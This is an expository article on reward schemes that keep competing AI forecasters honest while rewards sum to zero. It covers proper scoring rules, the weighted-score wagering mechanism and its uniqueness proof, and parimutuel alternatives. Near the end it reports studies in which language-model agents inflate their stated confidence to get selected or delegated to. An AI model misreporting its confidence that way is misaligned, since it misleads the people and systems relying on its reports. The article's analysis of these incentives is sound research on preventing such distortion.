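# Truthful zero-sum rewards for competing AI forecasters and debaters

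## Scoring forecasts, and why rewards might be made to sum to zero

A scoring rule turns a probability forecast and the eventual outcome into a number. Statisticians and meteorologists have graded forecasters with such rules since the 1950s, and developers now use them to train and rank AI models. The classical theory deals with one forecaster at a time. When several models forecast the same event, an organizer can instead reward each for doing better than the others. Such rewards are zero-sum, meaning that whatever one model gains, the rest lose. But a model may then beat its rivals by reporting something other than what it believes. Here, a model's "belief" means only the probability it would use to calculate its expected reward.

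Suppose three models forecast whether a central bank will cut its interest rate next month. Each puts one unit of reward into a pot, and after the decision the organizer divides the three units in proportion to the probability each model gave to what happened. This rule can reward a model for reporting a probability other than its true estimate. If one model estimates a 50% chance of a cut and both rivals report 99%, its expected share of the pot is 58.2% if it reports 50% and 60.0% if it reports 75%. The higher report gives it a larger share if the bank cuts, and it still takes nearly the whole pot if the bank does not, because the rivals gave that outcome only 1% each. Is there another way to divide the pot that makes 50% the best report?

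Similar contests already run at some scale. In spring 2026, the online forecasting platform Metaculus held a tournament in which 173 bots forecast 297 questions, with a $50,000 prize pool for outside developers. It ranked the bots by "peer scores", which measure how much better a forecaster did than everyone else on the same question. These scores always add up to zero on each question (Metaculus, *Scores FAQ*). The forecasts are also getting good enough to act on. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of the ten best bots trailed ten professional forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to be statistically significant.

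### Strictly proper scoring rules

The obvious scoring rule, which gives a forecast a score equal to the probability it assigned to the actual outcome, rewards exaggeration. Metaculus illustrates this with a fair die. A forecaster who believes a six has a one-in-six chance scores 0.72 on average by saying so, but 0.80 by saying 5%.

A strictly proper scoring rule closes this gap. Write s(p, x) for the score of a forecast p, where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, and let q be the forecaster's belief. The rule is strictly proper if the expected score, worked out with q, is highest at p = q and nowhere else. The best-known example comes from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a US Weather Bureau paper. In the form where higher is better, the Brier score is s(p, x) = 1 − (p − x)². The proof that it is strictly proper takes two lines:

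E[s(p, x)] = q[1 − (1 − p)²] + (1 − q)[1 − p²]

= 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it vanishes only at p = q. A report of p therefore costs exactly (p − q)² in expectation: a model that believes 70% and reports 90% gives up 0.04. (Signs vary between authors. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) observes that most recent work treats scores as penalties to minimize, which changes nothing of substance.)

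There are infinitely many such rules, and they share one structure. Let G(q) be the expected score of an honest forecaster with belief q. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give a rigorous version of a result by the statistician Leonard Savage. For a yes-or-no event, and apart from technicalities at 0 and 1, a rule is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex (bowl-shaped) and

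s(p, x) = G(p) + (x − p)G′(p).

A report p corresponds to the line that touches the bowl at p, and the expected score is the height of that line at q. The line lies below the bowl everywhere else, so the expected score reaches the bowl only when the report is honest (p = q). For the Brier score, G(q) = 1 − q(1 − q), which is lowest, at 0.75, when q = 0.5 and rises to 1 as the outcome becomes certain.

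The other rule in wide use is the logarithmic score: ln p if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it does not. It is strictly proper too, but the cost of a false report is now

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)],

the Kullback–Leibler divergence of information theory, and this has no upper limit. A model that believes 10% and reports 0% gives up 0.01 in expected Brier score. Under the logarithmic score its expected loss is infinite, because one time in ten it takes the logarithm of zero. Even short of that the score is lopsided. By Metaculus' figures, moving from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the forecast is right and loses 2.3 if it is wrong.

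In practice, people put a floor under the logarithmic score. Metaculus, for example, accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast, notes that the logarithmic score is exactly proper only without a floor. With one, a model whose belief lies beyond the floor no longer has a strict incentive to report it. The Brier score is easier to use for a shared pot because it stays between 0 and 1. *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* (Chen, Devanur and colleagues, 2014) requires that range of any score in the scheme it starts from, so that nobody can lose more than the amount they put at risk.

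Under a proper score, a model does best by reporting its current belief, even if that belief is badly wrong. Some proper scores also work better than others for training. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the same open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, under five strictly proper scores, with the same 7,076 questions and the same number of training steps, and tested the results on 965 other questions. Calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.110 before training, 0.043 after training on the logarithmic score and 0.057 after training on the Brier score. It was still 0.095 after training on a score that concentrates nearly all its sensitivity around 50%. The main comparison used one training run per score, so the difference between the Brier and logarithmic models deserves little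 weight. The last score's poor result is easier to believe, because properness requires the expected score to be highest for an honest report, but the score can still be nearly flat over much of the range.

### What "zero-sum" and "truthful" require

A reward scheme is zero-sum, or budget-balanced, if the models' net rewards add up to exactly zero for every set of reports and every outcome. If they added up to zero only on average, the organizer would have to make up the difference whenever the total was positive. A fixed pot of any size is zero-sum once each model's contribution is subtracted from its share. Weak budget balance requires only that the net rewards never add up to more than zero, so the organizer can keep a surplus but never pays in. For example, a zero-sum scheme becomes only weakly budget-balanced if the organizer also charges every model a small entry fee.

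A scheme can also be truthful in a stronger or weaker sense. In the stronger sense, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that a model maximizes its expected reward by reporting its belief, whatever the others report. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) applies this standard to its scheme for pooling language models' predictions. The weaker sense is honesty in equilibrium, where an honest report is best provided the others are honest too. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) uses equilibria because the forecasts it studies also influence a decision.

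Under the proportional split of the central-bank pot, honesty is an equilibrium but not a dominant strategy. If all three models believe the same q and two of them report it, the third does best by reporting q too. But if its rivals report 99%, a model that believes 50% can do better by reporting 75%. An organizer who relies on the equilibrium therefore has to trust that all the models share the same belief and that each model's rivals report it honestly, assumptions a dominant strategy would not require.

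*Randomized Wagering Mechanisms* (Chen, Liu and Wang, 2018) distinguishes weak truthfulness, where no lie does better than the truth, from strict truthfulness, where every lie does worse. Giving everyone a reward of zero is zero-sum and weakly truthful. Only strict truthfulness gives a model a reason to report its belief, so it matters more for most of what follows.

These definitions assume, among other things, that a model is risk-neutral, meaning that it maximizes its expected reward regardless of the spread. *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2008) defends this assumption for people on the ground that the sums at stake are small. But the prize structure can give even a forecaster who is risk-neutral about money a reason to gamble on their score. Metaculus divides tournament prize money in proportion to the square of each forecaster's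 total peer score and pays nothing for negative totals. Squaring makes a gamble worth more than a sure score with the same mean. Metaculus describes the method as "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions, which is a claim about many questions together, not about any single one.

The outcome must also eventually become known, and the models must report simultaneously so that none can copy or respond to another's report. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots for this reason. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, has each agent commit to its prediction on a blockchain before the outcome is known and reveal it later. Most of the results also assume that beliefs are fixed, meaning that a model would not revise its forecast after learning the others' reports, and that the forecasts do not affect the event.

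### Why want a zero sum

The original reason for making rewards sum to zero was financial. If a patron will pay for forecasts, an ordinary proper score paid to each forecaster separately is enough. Lambert and colleagues start from the case where no patron exists and the group has to finance its own rewards. Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, had earlier proposed zero-sum rewards for betting among several parties and for surveys with a fixed budget. The financial reason applies to AI models when independent companies enter them in a contest for cash, but not inside a training run, where a reward is just a number and nobody has to finance it.

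Comparability also matters in training. If an event's true chance is r, a perfectly informed forecaster has an expected Brier score of 1 − r(1 − r), which is 0.75 for a coin toss and 0.99 for a one-in-a-hundred event. A model that assigns a 15% chance to one-in-a-hundred events still averages 0.97, far above a flawless forecaster of coin tosses. Gneiting and Raftery warn that when scores come from different sets of weather forecasts, the difference partly reflects how predictable the weather was, as well as skill.

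Meteorologists usually correct for this with a "skill score", which divides the forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the improvement a perfect forecast would have achieved. Gneiting and Raftery note that this ratio is generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, though with the Brier score the gain from misreporting fades as the number of independent forecasts grows. Subtracting the reference score without dividing keeps a proper score proper. If two models forecast the same event and report p₁ and p₂, the expected difference between their Brier scores is (p₂ − r)² − (p₁ − r)², because the difficulty term r(1 − r) cancels. Metaculus justifies its peer score the same way, saying that it compensates for question difficulty and so makes forecasters who answered different questions easier to compare.

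The difficulty term also matters if a forecast can influence events. A model rewarded only on its own proper score earns more when events are more predictable. If it can raise an event's chance from 50% to 90%, its expected Brier score for an honest forecast rises from 0.75 to 0.91. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, shows that strictly proper scores can reward this kind of manipulation. Under a zero-sum reward, the rival's score rises too, so raising the chance earns neither model anything if both know the new chance and report it. Hudson builds on this idea.

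### The two-model case

With two models, rewards can sum to zero and still make truthful reporting optimal. Model 1 receives s(p₁, x) − s(p₂, x) and model 2 receives the negative of that amount, so the rewards cancel for every pair of reports and every outcome. Model 1 cannot influence s(p₂, x), so it can raise its expected reward only by raising its own expected score. Under a strictly proper rule, that expected score is highest only when model 1 reports its true belief. This holds whatever model 2 reports, and the same argument applies to model 2, so honesty is a dominant strategy for both.

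Suppose model 1 assigns an event a probability of 80%, model 2 assigns it 50%, and both report these probabilities truthfully. The organizer uses the Brier score and rewards each model with its own score minus the other's. If the event happens, the scores are 0.96 and 0.75, so model 1 gains 0.21. If it does not, the scores are 0.36 and 0.75, so model 1 loses 0.39. Under its own probability, model 1's expected reward is 0.8 × 0.21 − 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.09, which is the square of the disagreement, (0.8 − 0.5)². Model 2's expected reward under its own probability is also 0.09. These expectations cannot both be correct, because the rewards sum to zero. Still, neither model has an expected loss from taking part under its own probability, and neither can raise its expected reward by misreporting that probability.

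It matters that the reward is the margin between the two scores rather than a prize for winning. *Probability elicitation, scoring rules, and competition among forecasters* models forecasters who receive a proper score but also care about doing better than a rival, and finds that they typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1. Rewarding the difference in scores is just as competitive, but it keeps honesty optimal because each extra point of expected score counts the same whether the model is ahead or behind.

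So rewards can sum to zero and still make honesty a dominant strategy. The difficulty of the general problem must come from further requirements, such as letting models put different amounts at risk or ruling out any report that guarantees a profit.

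## Paying each model for beating the average, with equal and unequal stakes

With two models, an organizer can compare each score with the rival's. With more than two, the obvious substitute is the average score of all the rivals. Kilgour and Gerchak's *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* introduced this rule for forecasters who all have the same amount at risk. If n models forecast an event, model i receives

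s(pᵢ, x) − [the average of s(pⱼ, x) over the other n − 1 models].

In the sum of all the rewards, each score appears once with weight 1 and n − 1 times with weight −1/(n − 1), so the total is zero in every outcome. As with two models, honesty is a dominant strategy because no model can influence its rivals' scores.

Under the Brier score, these rewards amount to a set of two-way bets. Garrabrant (2014), in *Even Odds*, worked out the two-person bet as a way to settle arguments. Suppose one person is 99% sure of a claim, the other puts it at 67%, and both are willing to risk up to $25. The first stakes $13.28 and the second $2.72. Each then expects to gain $2.56, which is $25 times the squared difference between their probabilities. A commenter on the post extended the bet to n people by subtracting the others' average score from each person's own. Expected gains are equal only for two people,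 though the commenter said they would be equal for everyone under the Brier score. If three models honestly forecast 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, each expects the average of its squared distances from its rivals, which gives 0.17, 0.065 and 0.145. The middle model expects the least because its forecast is closest to the others.

*An axiomatic characterization of wagering mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2015) points out two drawbacks of the rule: forecasters can't choose how much to risk, and a forecaster can profit by entering under several names. Suppose the model that forecasts 0.8 enters twice. Each copy then faces three rivals, including the other copy, and has an expected payoff of 0.113. Their combined expected payoff is 0.227, a third more than that of a single entry.

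### Adding stakes

The weighted-score wagering mechanism, which Lambert and colleagues proposed in 2008, removes both drawbacks. Each model puts a stake mᵢ behind its forecast. Let M be the sum of all the stakes. Model i's net reward is

Rᵢ = mᵢ[s(pᵢ, x) − Σ mⱼs(pⱼ, x)/M],

where the sum runs over all the models, including i. In words, a model earns its stake times the gap between its score and the stake-weighted average score. The score has to lie between 0 and 1, so that no model can lose more than it staked.

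The rewards sum to zero because the stakes sum to M:

Σ Rᵢ = Σ mᵢs(pᵢ, x) − M · Σ mⱼs(pⱼ, x)/M = 0.

Honesty takes slightly more checking. The average contains the model's own score, so a better score also raises the bar that the model has to clear. Collecting the terms that contain s(pᵢ, x) shows how much this matters:

Rᵢ = mᵢ(1 − mᵢ/M)s(pᵢ, x) − (mᵢ/M) Σ mⱼs(pⱼ, x), with the sum now over the rivals only.

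The model cannot affect the second term. The factor mᵢ(1 − mᵢ/M) is positive as long as at least one rival has a stake, so the model still does best by maximizing its own expected score, and honesty remains a dominant strategy.

The factor also measures how much a model loses by misreporting. Under the Brier score, a report that is off by d lowers the model's expected reward by mᵢ(1 − mᵢ/M)d². A model that holds 99% of the total stake has a factor of 0.0099M, the same as a model that holds 1%. A model with a very large stake therefore has little reason to be careful, since the average it has to beat is mostly its own score.

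When every stake is 1, the reward is Kilgour and Gerchak's multiplied by (n − 1)/n. This factor makes the scheme sybilproof. If a model splits its stake among several identities that submit the same report, the weighted average and the model's combined stake don't change, so nobody's total reward changes.

The scheme also works for forecasts that aren't probabilities. For a quantity x between 0 and 1, such as a market share, Lambert and colleagues' formula with the score 1 − |m − x| elicits each model's median estimate m.

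### A worked example

Suppose three models forecast 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, with stakes of 2, 1 and 1, and the organizer uses the Brier score. If the event happens, the scores are 0.96, 0.75 and 0.51, and the stake-weighted average is 0.795. If it does not happen, the scores are 0.36, 0.75 and 0.91, and the average is 0.595.

| Forecast | Stake | Reward if the event happens | Reward if it does not | Expected reward by the model's own belief |
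|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | +0.33 | −0.47 | +0.17 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.045 | +0.155 | +0.055 |
| 0.3 | 1 | −0.285 | +0.315 | +0.135 |
| Total | 4 | 0 | 0 | +0.36 |

As with two models, everyone expects to gain. To see where the 0.36 comes from, it helps to write the reward as a sum of bets between pairs of models, as Lambert and colleagues do in the 2015 paper:

Rᵢ = Σ (mᵢmⱼ/M)[s(pᵢ, x) − s(pⱼ, x)], summing over the rivals j.

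Under the Brier score, the difference in brackets equals 2(pᵢ − pⱼ)[x − (pᵢ + pⱼ)/2]. This is what a trader would earn by buying 2(pᵢ − pⱼ) contracts, each worth 1 if the event happens, at a price halfway between the two forecasts. Garrabrant's bettors put $13.28 and $2.72 into a $16 pot, which is a price of 83%, midway between 67% and 99%. The contracts are worth more than the price according to the higher forecast and less according to the lower one. Under its own forecast, each model has an expected gain of mᵢmⱼ/M times the squared difference between the forecasts.

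In the example, the models at 0.8 and 0.3 each have an expected reward of 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 from their bet with each other, calculated from their own probabilities. The expected reward is 0.045 each for the models at 0.8 and 0.5, and 0.01 each for those at 0.5 and 0.3. These amounts add up to the last column of the table. The total is positive only because the table adds expectations calculated from three different probabilities. Under any single probability it would be zero. If the event's true chance is 50%, for example, the expected rewards are −0.07 for the model at 0.8, +0.055 for the model at 0.5 and +0.015 for the model at 0.3.

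The same reasoning gives the participation guarantee in general. Under a model's own belief, no report has a higher expected score than its honest one, so it expects to score at least the weighted average. Pennock, Syrgkanis and Vaughan see a problem with this in *Bounded Rationality in Wagering Mechanisms*. If every participant expects to gain but the actual gains and losses sum to zero, they can all work out that someone is too optimistic. They think fixed beliefs may be defensible in a single isolated game, but that in repeated play at least one participant should soon notice the gap between what it expects and what it receives.

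The bets also make normality easy to see. If the model at 0.3 moved to 0.8, its expected score would rise under the first model's beliefs, and the first model would no longer expect to win 0.125 from it. The first model's expected reward would fall from 0.17 to 0.045. In general, if a rival j's expected score rises by some amount under model i's beliefs, model i's expected reward falls by mᵢmⱼ/M times that amount.

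Leaving each model's own score out of the average would stop the rewards from summing to zero when stakes are unequal. In the example, multiplying each model's stake by the gap between its score and its rivals' weighted average gives +0.66, −0.06 and −0.38 if the event happens, and the organizer has to supply the extra 0.22. If the event does not happen, the organizer keeps about 0.31. Luo and colleagues accept an imbalance of this kind in their scheme for language models, which uses a leave-one-out baseline because of how models choose their stakes. They add a charge on stakes, which caps the organizer's loss.

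An organizer who is willing to pay can also keep the weighted-score formula and join the pool as another forecaster, with its own estimate and stake. The rewards still sum to zero, counting the organizer's result. On average, a model wins some of the organizer's money only if its forecast is closer to the true chance than the organizer's. Lambert and colleagues therefore suggested this in 2015 as a way to attract informed forecasters but not uninformed ones.

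### The uniqueness theorem

In 2008 Lambert and colleagues proved that weighted-score wagering mechanisms are the only schemes that are zero-sum, anonymous, truthful, normal and sybilproof. Anonymous means that a reward depends on a model's report and stake and not on which model it is. The proof covers schemes in which models submit a report and a stake, no model can lose more than its stake, and the payouts are smooth (twice continuously differentiable in the reports). The organizer's only remaining choice is which strictly proper score to use. The score must lie between 0 and 1, and the choice may depend on the total stake M.

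The proof brings in the axioms a few at a time. The version below is for a yes-or-no event, where the algebra is shortest.

It starts with the stakes held fixed and shows that no reward can depend on an interaction between two reports. Let Rₖ(x) be model k's reward in outcome x, as a function of everyone's reports, and consider how it changes with model i's report pᵢ. If k is i itself, truthfulness requires that the expected reward, worked out with the probability pᵢ, be at its peak when i reports pᵢ. If k is some other model, normality requires that the same expectation be at its lowest there, because a model that believes pᵢ cannot face a better report from i than pᵢ. At a peak or a trough the slope is zero, so in both cases

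pᵢ ∂Rₖ(1)/∂pᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) ∂Rₖ(0)/∂pᵢ = 0.

This equation holds for every report that another model j might make, so it stays true when both sides are differentiated with respect to pⱼ. Write D(x) for the cross-derivative ∂²Rₖ(x)/∂pᵢ∂pⱼ. Then

pᵢD(1) + (1 − pᵢ)D(0) = 0,

and, by the same argument with i and j exchanged,

pⱼD(1) + (1 − pⱼ)D(0) = 0.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives (pᵢ − pⱼ)[D(1) − D(0)] = 0. Wherever the two reports differ, D(1) and D(0) must be equal, and then either equation forces both to be zero. By continuity, both are also zero where the reports are equal. A function whose cross-derivatives are all zero is a sum of functions of one variable each, so model k's reward is a term in its own report minus a separate term for each rival's report. Truthfulness makes the first term a strictly proper score, and normality makes each of the other terms strictly proper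 too.

There could still be n² different scores, one for each pair of models. Anonymity reduces this number, leaving only two when all the stakes are equal: a score f that determines how much a model gains from its own report, and a score g that determines how much it loses from a rival's report.

Model 1's report enters the total payment once through f and n − 1 times through g. The zero-sum condition keeps this total fixed when model 1 changes its report, so f and (n − 1)g must have the same slope everywhere. Each model therefore receives f of its own report minus the average of f over its rivals' reports. This is Kilgour and Gerchak's rule, and Lambert and colleagues conclude, without yet using sybilproofness, that it is the only zero-sum, anonymous, truthful and normal rule for forecasters who put up no stakes.

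Sybilproofness is what carries the result over to unequal stakes. Suppose every stake is a whole number of small units, so that model i stakes kᵢ units and all the models together stake N. Sybilproofness means that model i must receive the same total as kᵢ separate identities that each stake one unit and report pᵢ. Those identities all have equal stakes, so the equal-stakes formula applies to them. Their combined reward is

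kᵢ[N/(N − 1)][f(pᵢ, x) − Σ kⱼf(pⱼ, x)/N].

This is the weighted-score formula, apart from the constant N/(N − 1) and the size of the unit, which can both be absorbed into the score. In the worked example, the model with a stake of 2 becomes two identities that each forecast 0.8, competing with one at 0.5 and one at 0.3. If the event happens, each copy earns 0.165, so the model earns the 0.33 shown in the table. Halving the unit cannot change anyone's total either, so the resulting score must depend only on the total stake, not on the units. Stakes that are not whole numbers of units can be approximated as closely as one likes by stakes that are, so the formula extends to them by continuity.

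The last step fixes the range of the score. Suppose a model with a tiny stake gets the lowest possible score, while a rival with nearly all the stake gets the highest. The first model loses its stake times the gap between the two scores. It cannot lose more than it staked, so the gap is at most 1, and the organizer can shift the score to lie between 0 and 1 without changing any reward.

The 2015 paper reaches a narrower result from somewhat different axioms. It replaces truthfulness and normality with the stronger requirement that a model's expected share of the pot rise whenever its report moves closer to the event's true chance, and fall whenever a rival's report does. A report that is 0.1 too high must then earn the same expected share as one that is 0.1 too low. Only the Brier score has this symmetry, up to rescaling or adding a term that depends only on the outcome.

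The paper also adds an axiom called homogeneity. If every model multiplies its stake by the same number, each model's share of the pot stays the same, so it makes no difference whether the stakes are in dollars or cents. Under these axioms the only possible rewards are

Rᵢ = κ Σ (mᵢmⱼ/M)[(pⱼ − x)² − (pᵢ − x)²], summing over the rivals j,

for some constant κ between 0 and 1. Without homogeneity, κ could vary with the total stake, and an organizer could, for example, shrink the transfers as the pot grows. Lambert and colleagues call the axiom "useful but not essential" for this reason, since it rules out very little. They set κ to 1, because with any smaller value every model gets back a fixed part of its stake even in the worst case. They also show that a weaker accuracy axiom, under which a model has to gain only by moving all the way to the true chance, lets any smooth proper score between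 0 and 1 back in.

### What the axioms cost

The most a model can earn is mᵢ(1 − mᵢ/M), when it scores 1 and all its rivals score 0, so its profit never exceeds its stake. Lambert and colleagues derive this limit as a corollary of the uniqueness theorem, so it applies to every scheme that satisfies the axioms. A model can lose at most its stake, which limits the range of the score, and that range in turn limits what a model can win.

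This is very different from ordinary betting, where a correct bet on a 100-to-1 outsider returns many times the stake. Suppose 99 models are certain that an event will happen, one is certain that it will not, and each has staked 1 unit. If the event does not happen, the model that disagreed earns 0.99 units.

Losses are usually small too. With the Brier score, a model that reports 0.8 scores at least 0.36, so it can never lose more than 64% of its stake. A model that reports 0.5 can never lose more than 25%. Losses approach these limits only when the rivals are perfectly right and hold nearly all the stakes. In the worked example, the largest possible losses are 23.5%, 4.5% and 28.5% of the models' stakes. If several models all give a rare event a probability between 1% and 5% and it does not happen, their scores differ by at most 0.0024, so each model gains or loses almost nothing.

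Chen and colleagues, in their work on randomized mechanisms, object that losses this small go against the spirit of betting because the stake no longer works as a budget. After a commenter on *Even Odds* introduced the two-person version to a betting thread, two prominent users there made the same complaint, saying they would not use it again because their bets were much smaller than they expected.

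This matters more when the stakes are money, because a forecaster may not bother to do research for a possible gain of 4% of its stake. In a training run, the stakes are only numbers, so a developer can multiply every reward by 100. The rewards remain zero-sum, truthful, normal and sybilproof, and the only guarantee removed is that no model loses more than its stake.

Where that guarantee matters, randomization can put more of each stake at risk. Lambert and colleagues suggest flipping a coin and using an ordinary strictly proper score on heads. On tails, the organizer uses a cruder score that gives 1 to a forecast on the right side of 50% and 0 to a forecast on the wrong side. The crude score is only weakly truthful, because a model that believes 80% gets nothing extra for reporting 80% instead of 60%. But the chance of heads is enough to make honesty strictly best overall. (Their formula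 gives a report of exactly 50% a score of 1 whether or not the event happens, which would make it the best report on tails. Scoring it one half fixes this.) With this fix, tails raises the largest possible losses in the worked example from 0.47 to 0.75 for the model at 0.8 and from 0.285 to 0.625 for the model at 0.3. A model's largest possible loss still approaches its whole stake only as its rivals' combined stake becomes very large.

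A second variant makes the score more sensitive where the forecasts fall. The organizer divides the models into two halves in every possible way. In each division, one half competes for a small part of its stakes under a score tuned to the region where the other half's reports fall. No model can influence the score it competes under, so honesty is still a dominant strategy. The rewards still sum to zero and the participation guarantee still holds, but the variant is neither normal nor sybilproof.

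This second variant shows that the uniqueness result depends heavily on normality and sybilproofness, since many other schemes are truthful and zero-sum. Sybilproofness is important in an open contest, where anyone can register more accounts. It matters less to a developer who runs all the models and knows how many there are, so such a developer can choose from more schemes than the theorem suggests. The five axioms also do not cover everything an organizer might want. For example, Chen and colleagues observed in 2014 that the weighted-score mechanism lets a model make a riskless profit when its rivals disagree.

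### Sharing the pot in proportion to stake times score

If the complaint is that winnings are capped, there is an older way to lift the cap. In parimutuel betting, the system used at many racetracks, the winners divide the whole pool in proportion to what they staked. A parimutuel-score scheme does the same with graded scores. Each model stakes mᵢ and receives

M · mᵢs(pᵢ, x)/Σ mⱼs(pⱼ, x).

The payouts always add up to M, so net rewards sum to zero. The scheme is anonymous and sybilproof. A lone winner can take all of M, so the dissenter who earned 0.99 units against 99 confident rivals would earn 99 units here.

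The scheme is not truthful, even with a strictly proper score. Suppose two models stake the same amount, and one reports 0.5 while the other believes 0.8. Under the Brier score, the second model expects 51.4% of the pot if it reports 0.8 and 52.0% if it reports 0.7, which is about the best it can do. A model's score is now in both the numerator and the denominator of its share, so each extra point of score adds less than the last. A model that already scores well if the event happens therefore gains more by improving its score for the other outcome, which it does by reporting a lower probability than it believes.

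How far the model should shade its report depends on the rival's report. If the rival reports 0.1, the model's best report is about 0.63, and if the rival reports 0.9, it is about 0.72. When both models believe 0.8 and one reports 0.8, the other does best by reporting about 0.70, so honesty is not an equilibrium even between models that agree. In this respect the scheme is worse than simply splitting the central-bank pot in proportion to probability, where honesty was an equilibrium.

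Having many participants is not enough to make honesty optimal. Lambert and colleagues argue that the scheme is approximately truthful in many practical situations, because with many participants no one model has much influence over the denominator. Each model's influence is indeed small, but the denominator still depends on the outcome. Suppose a model believes 0.8 and faces a large crowd that all report 0.9. If the event happens, each member of the crowd scores 0.99. If it does not, each scores 0.19, and every point of the model's own score is worth about five times as much. The model does best by reporting about 0.43, on the other side of 50% from its belief. Large numbers help only when the crowd's average score is about the same in both outcomes, for example when its forecasts are close to 50%.

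The participation guarantee also fails. If the crowd reports 0.7 instead, a model that believes 0.8 and reports it honestly expects to lose about 1.5% of its stake. It would do better to copy the crowd, because it would then always get back exactly its stake.

Lambert and colleagues describe these schemes as closely related to the one in Johnstone's *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule* (2007). Johnstone modified Kilgour and Gerchak's rule to imitate a betting market among forecasters who each try to maximize their long-run wealth and ruin the others. The modified rule is not proper, but Johnstone defends it by arguing that near honesty is an equilibrium under realistic conditions. Freeman and Pennock's *An Axiomatic View of the Parimutuel Consensus Wagering Mechanism* studies another parimutuel scheme, in which a proxy places the best bets for each participant given everyone else's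 bets. This scheme is also zero-sum, anonymous and sybilproof, but like Johnstone's, it is not truthful.

Some designs combine the two approaches. *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) describes a market in which a client pays for forecasts. The market redistributes the forecasters' own stakes by the weighted-score formula and divides the client's payment in proportion to stake times score. The paper calls the result "conditionally truthful". Redistributing the stakes rewards honesty, but dividing the client's payment this way brings back the incentive to shade forecasts, and that incentive should matter more as the payment grows relative to the stakes.

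The two formulas are closer than they look. In the parimutuel-score scheme, model i's net reward is

mᵢ[M · s(pᵢ, x)/Σ mⱼs(pⱼ, x) − 1].

Multiplying every model's net reward by the stake-weighted average score, Σ mⱼs(pⱼ, x)/M, gives

mᵢ[s(pᵢ, x) − Σ mⱼs(pⱼ, x)/M],

which is the weighted-score mechanism. Lambert and colleagues derive their scheme this way in the 2015 paper, starting from a horse race in which every bettor scores 1 or 0. The multiplication removes the troublesome denominator, and each model's expected reward again rises in a straight line with its own expected score. It also shrinks the transfers most when the average score is low, which is exactly when a model that was right against the crowd would have won many times its stake.

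## Whether a stake can be an honest report of confidence

The weighted-score formula takes the stakes as given. An organizer who pools the forecasts would like a model that knows more about a question to stake more on its forecast and so count for more in the pool. In *Putting Your Money Where Your Mouth Is*, Fang, Stinchcombe and Whinston (2007) designed a betting platform for people in which the size of a bet was meant to indicate how precise the bettor's information was.

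In a zero-sum reward scheme, "confidence" can mean three things. It can be the forecast itself, since a forecast of 95% expresses more confidence in the event than one of 60%. It can be a weight that the organizer computes from the forecast, such as its distance from 50%. Or it can be a stake that the model chooses separately. A strictly proper score makes an honest forecast the best choice in expectation, but only if the weight and the stake don't change that incentive.

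### Weights computed from the forecast

Suppose the organizer sets a model's stake at |2p − 1|, which is 0 for a forecast of 50% and 1 for a forecast of 0% or 100%. The model competes with a single rival that reports 0.5, and its reward is its stake times its Brier advantage:

|2p − 1| × [s(p, x) − s(0.5, x)].

A model that believes q and reports p has an expected Brier advantage of (q − 0.5)² − (p − q)². If it believes 0.70 and reports 0.70, the advantage is 0.04 and the stake is 0.4, so the expected reward is their product, 0.016. If it reports 0.77 instead, the advantage falls to 0.035 but the stake rises to 0.54, and the expected reward rises to 0.019.

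If u is the report's distance above 0.5 and v is the belief's, the expected reward is 2u(2uv − u²) = 4u²v − 2u³. Its slope with respect to u, 8uv − 6u², is zero at u = 4v/3, so the model does best to exaggerate its distance from 0.5 by a third. With a belief of 0.70, it should report about 0.77, and with a belief of 0.875 or more, it should report 1.

Changing the formula for the weight would not remove the incentive to exaggerate. The expected score peaks at the honest report, so a slight exaggeration barely lowers it, while the weight rises in proportion to the exaggeration. Any smooth weight that grows with confidence therefore rewards slight exaggeration whenever an honest model's expected score, by its own beliefs, is higher than its rival's. With fixed beliefs, this is true whenever the two disagree.

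Many systems of language models use weights of this kind, although mostly to combine answers rather than to reward them. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes one called ReConcile, which rescales the models' stated confidence, adds it up for each answer, and picks the answer with the largest total. If a model gains anything from being influential, the same problem appears even when the organizer rewards it only by a proper score. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose stated confidence decides which of them a coordinator selects. Suppose an agent gains b from being selected, and the Brier score has weight η. Overstating confidence by d to get over the cutoff adds ηd² to the agent's expected penalty, so the agent benefits whenever b > ηd². With η = 1 and b = 0.04, it benefits from any overstatement below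 0.2 that gets it selected.

They then tested this on Qwen and DeepSeek models. With the answers and evidence held fixed, each model restated its confidence under different announced payoffs. When agents were rewarded only for being selected, stated confidence rose by 0.218 on average compared with a neutral request, and 95.8% of the agents in a position to cross the cutoff did so. Adding a Brier score to the reward cut the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed. Subtracting the value of selection from the agent's reward worked. In a version where a tool told the agents the expected payoff of each possible report, the average distortion was 0.325 under the plain Brier score and at most 0.014 under two schemes with this subtraction. The organizer has to know exactly what selection is worth to each agent, which is plausible when agents compete for points inside a platform and much less so when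 the agent is a company that wants customers. *The Confidence Game* (2026) studies a case closer to the second, in which an agent earns more when a user delegates tasks to it, and finds that a language model in this position inflates its confidence in nearly every state of the game.

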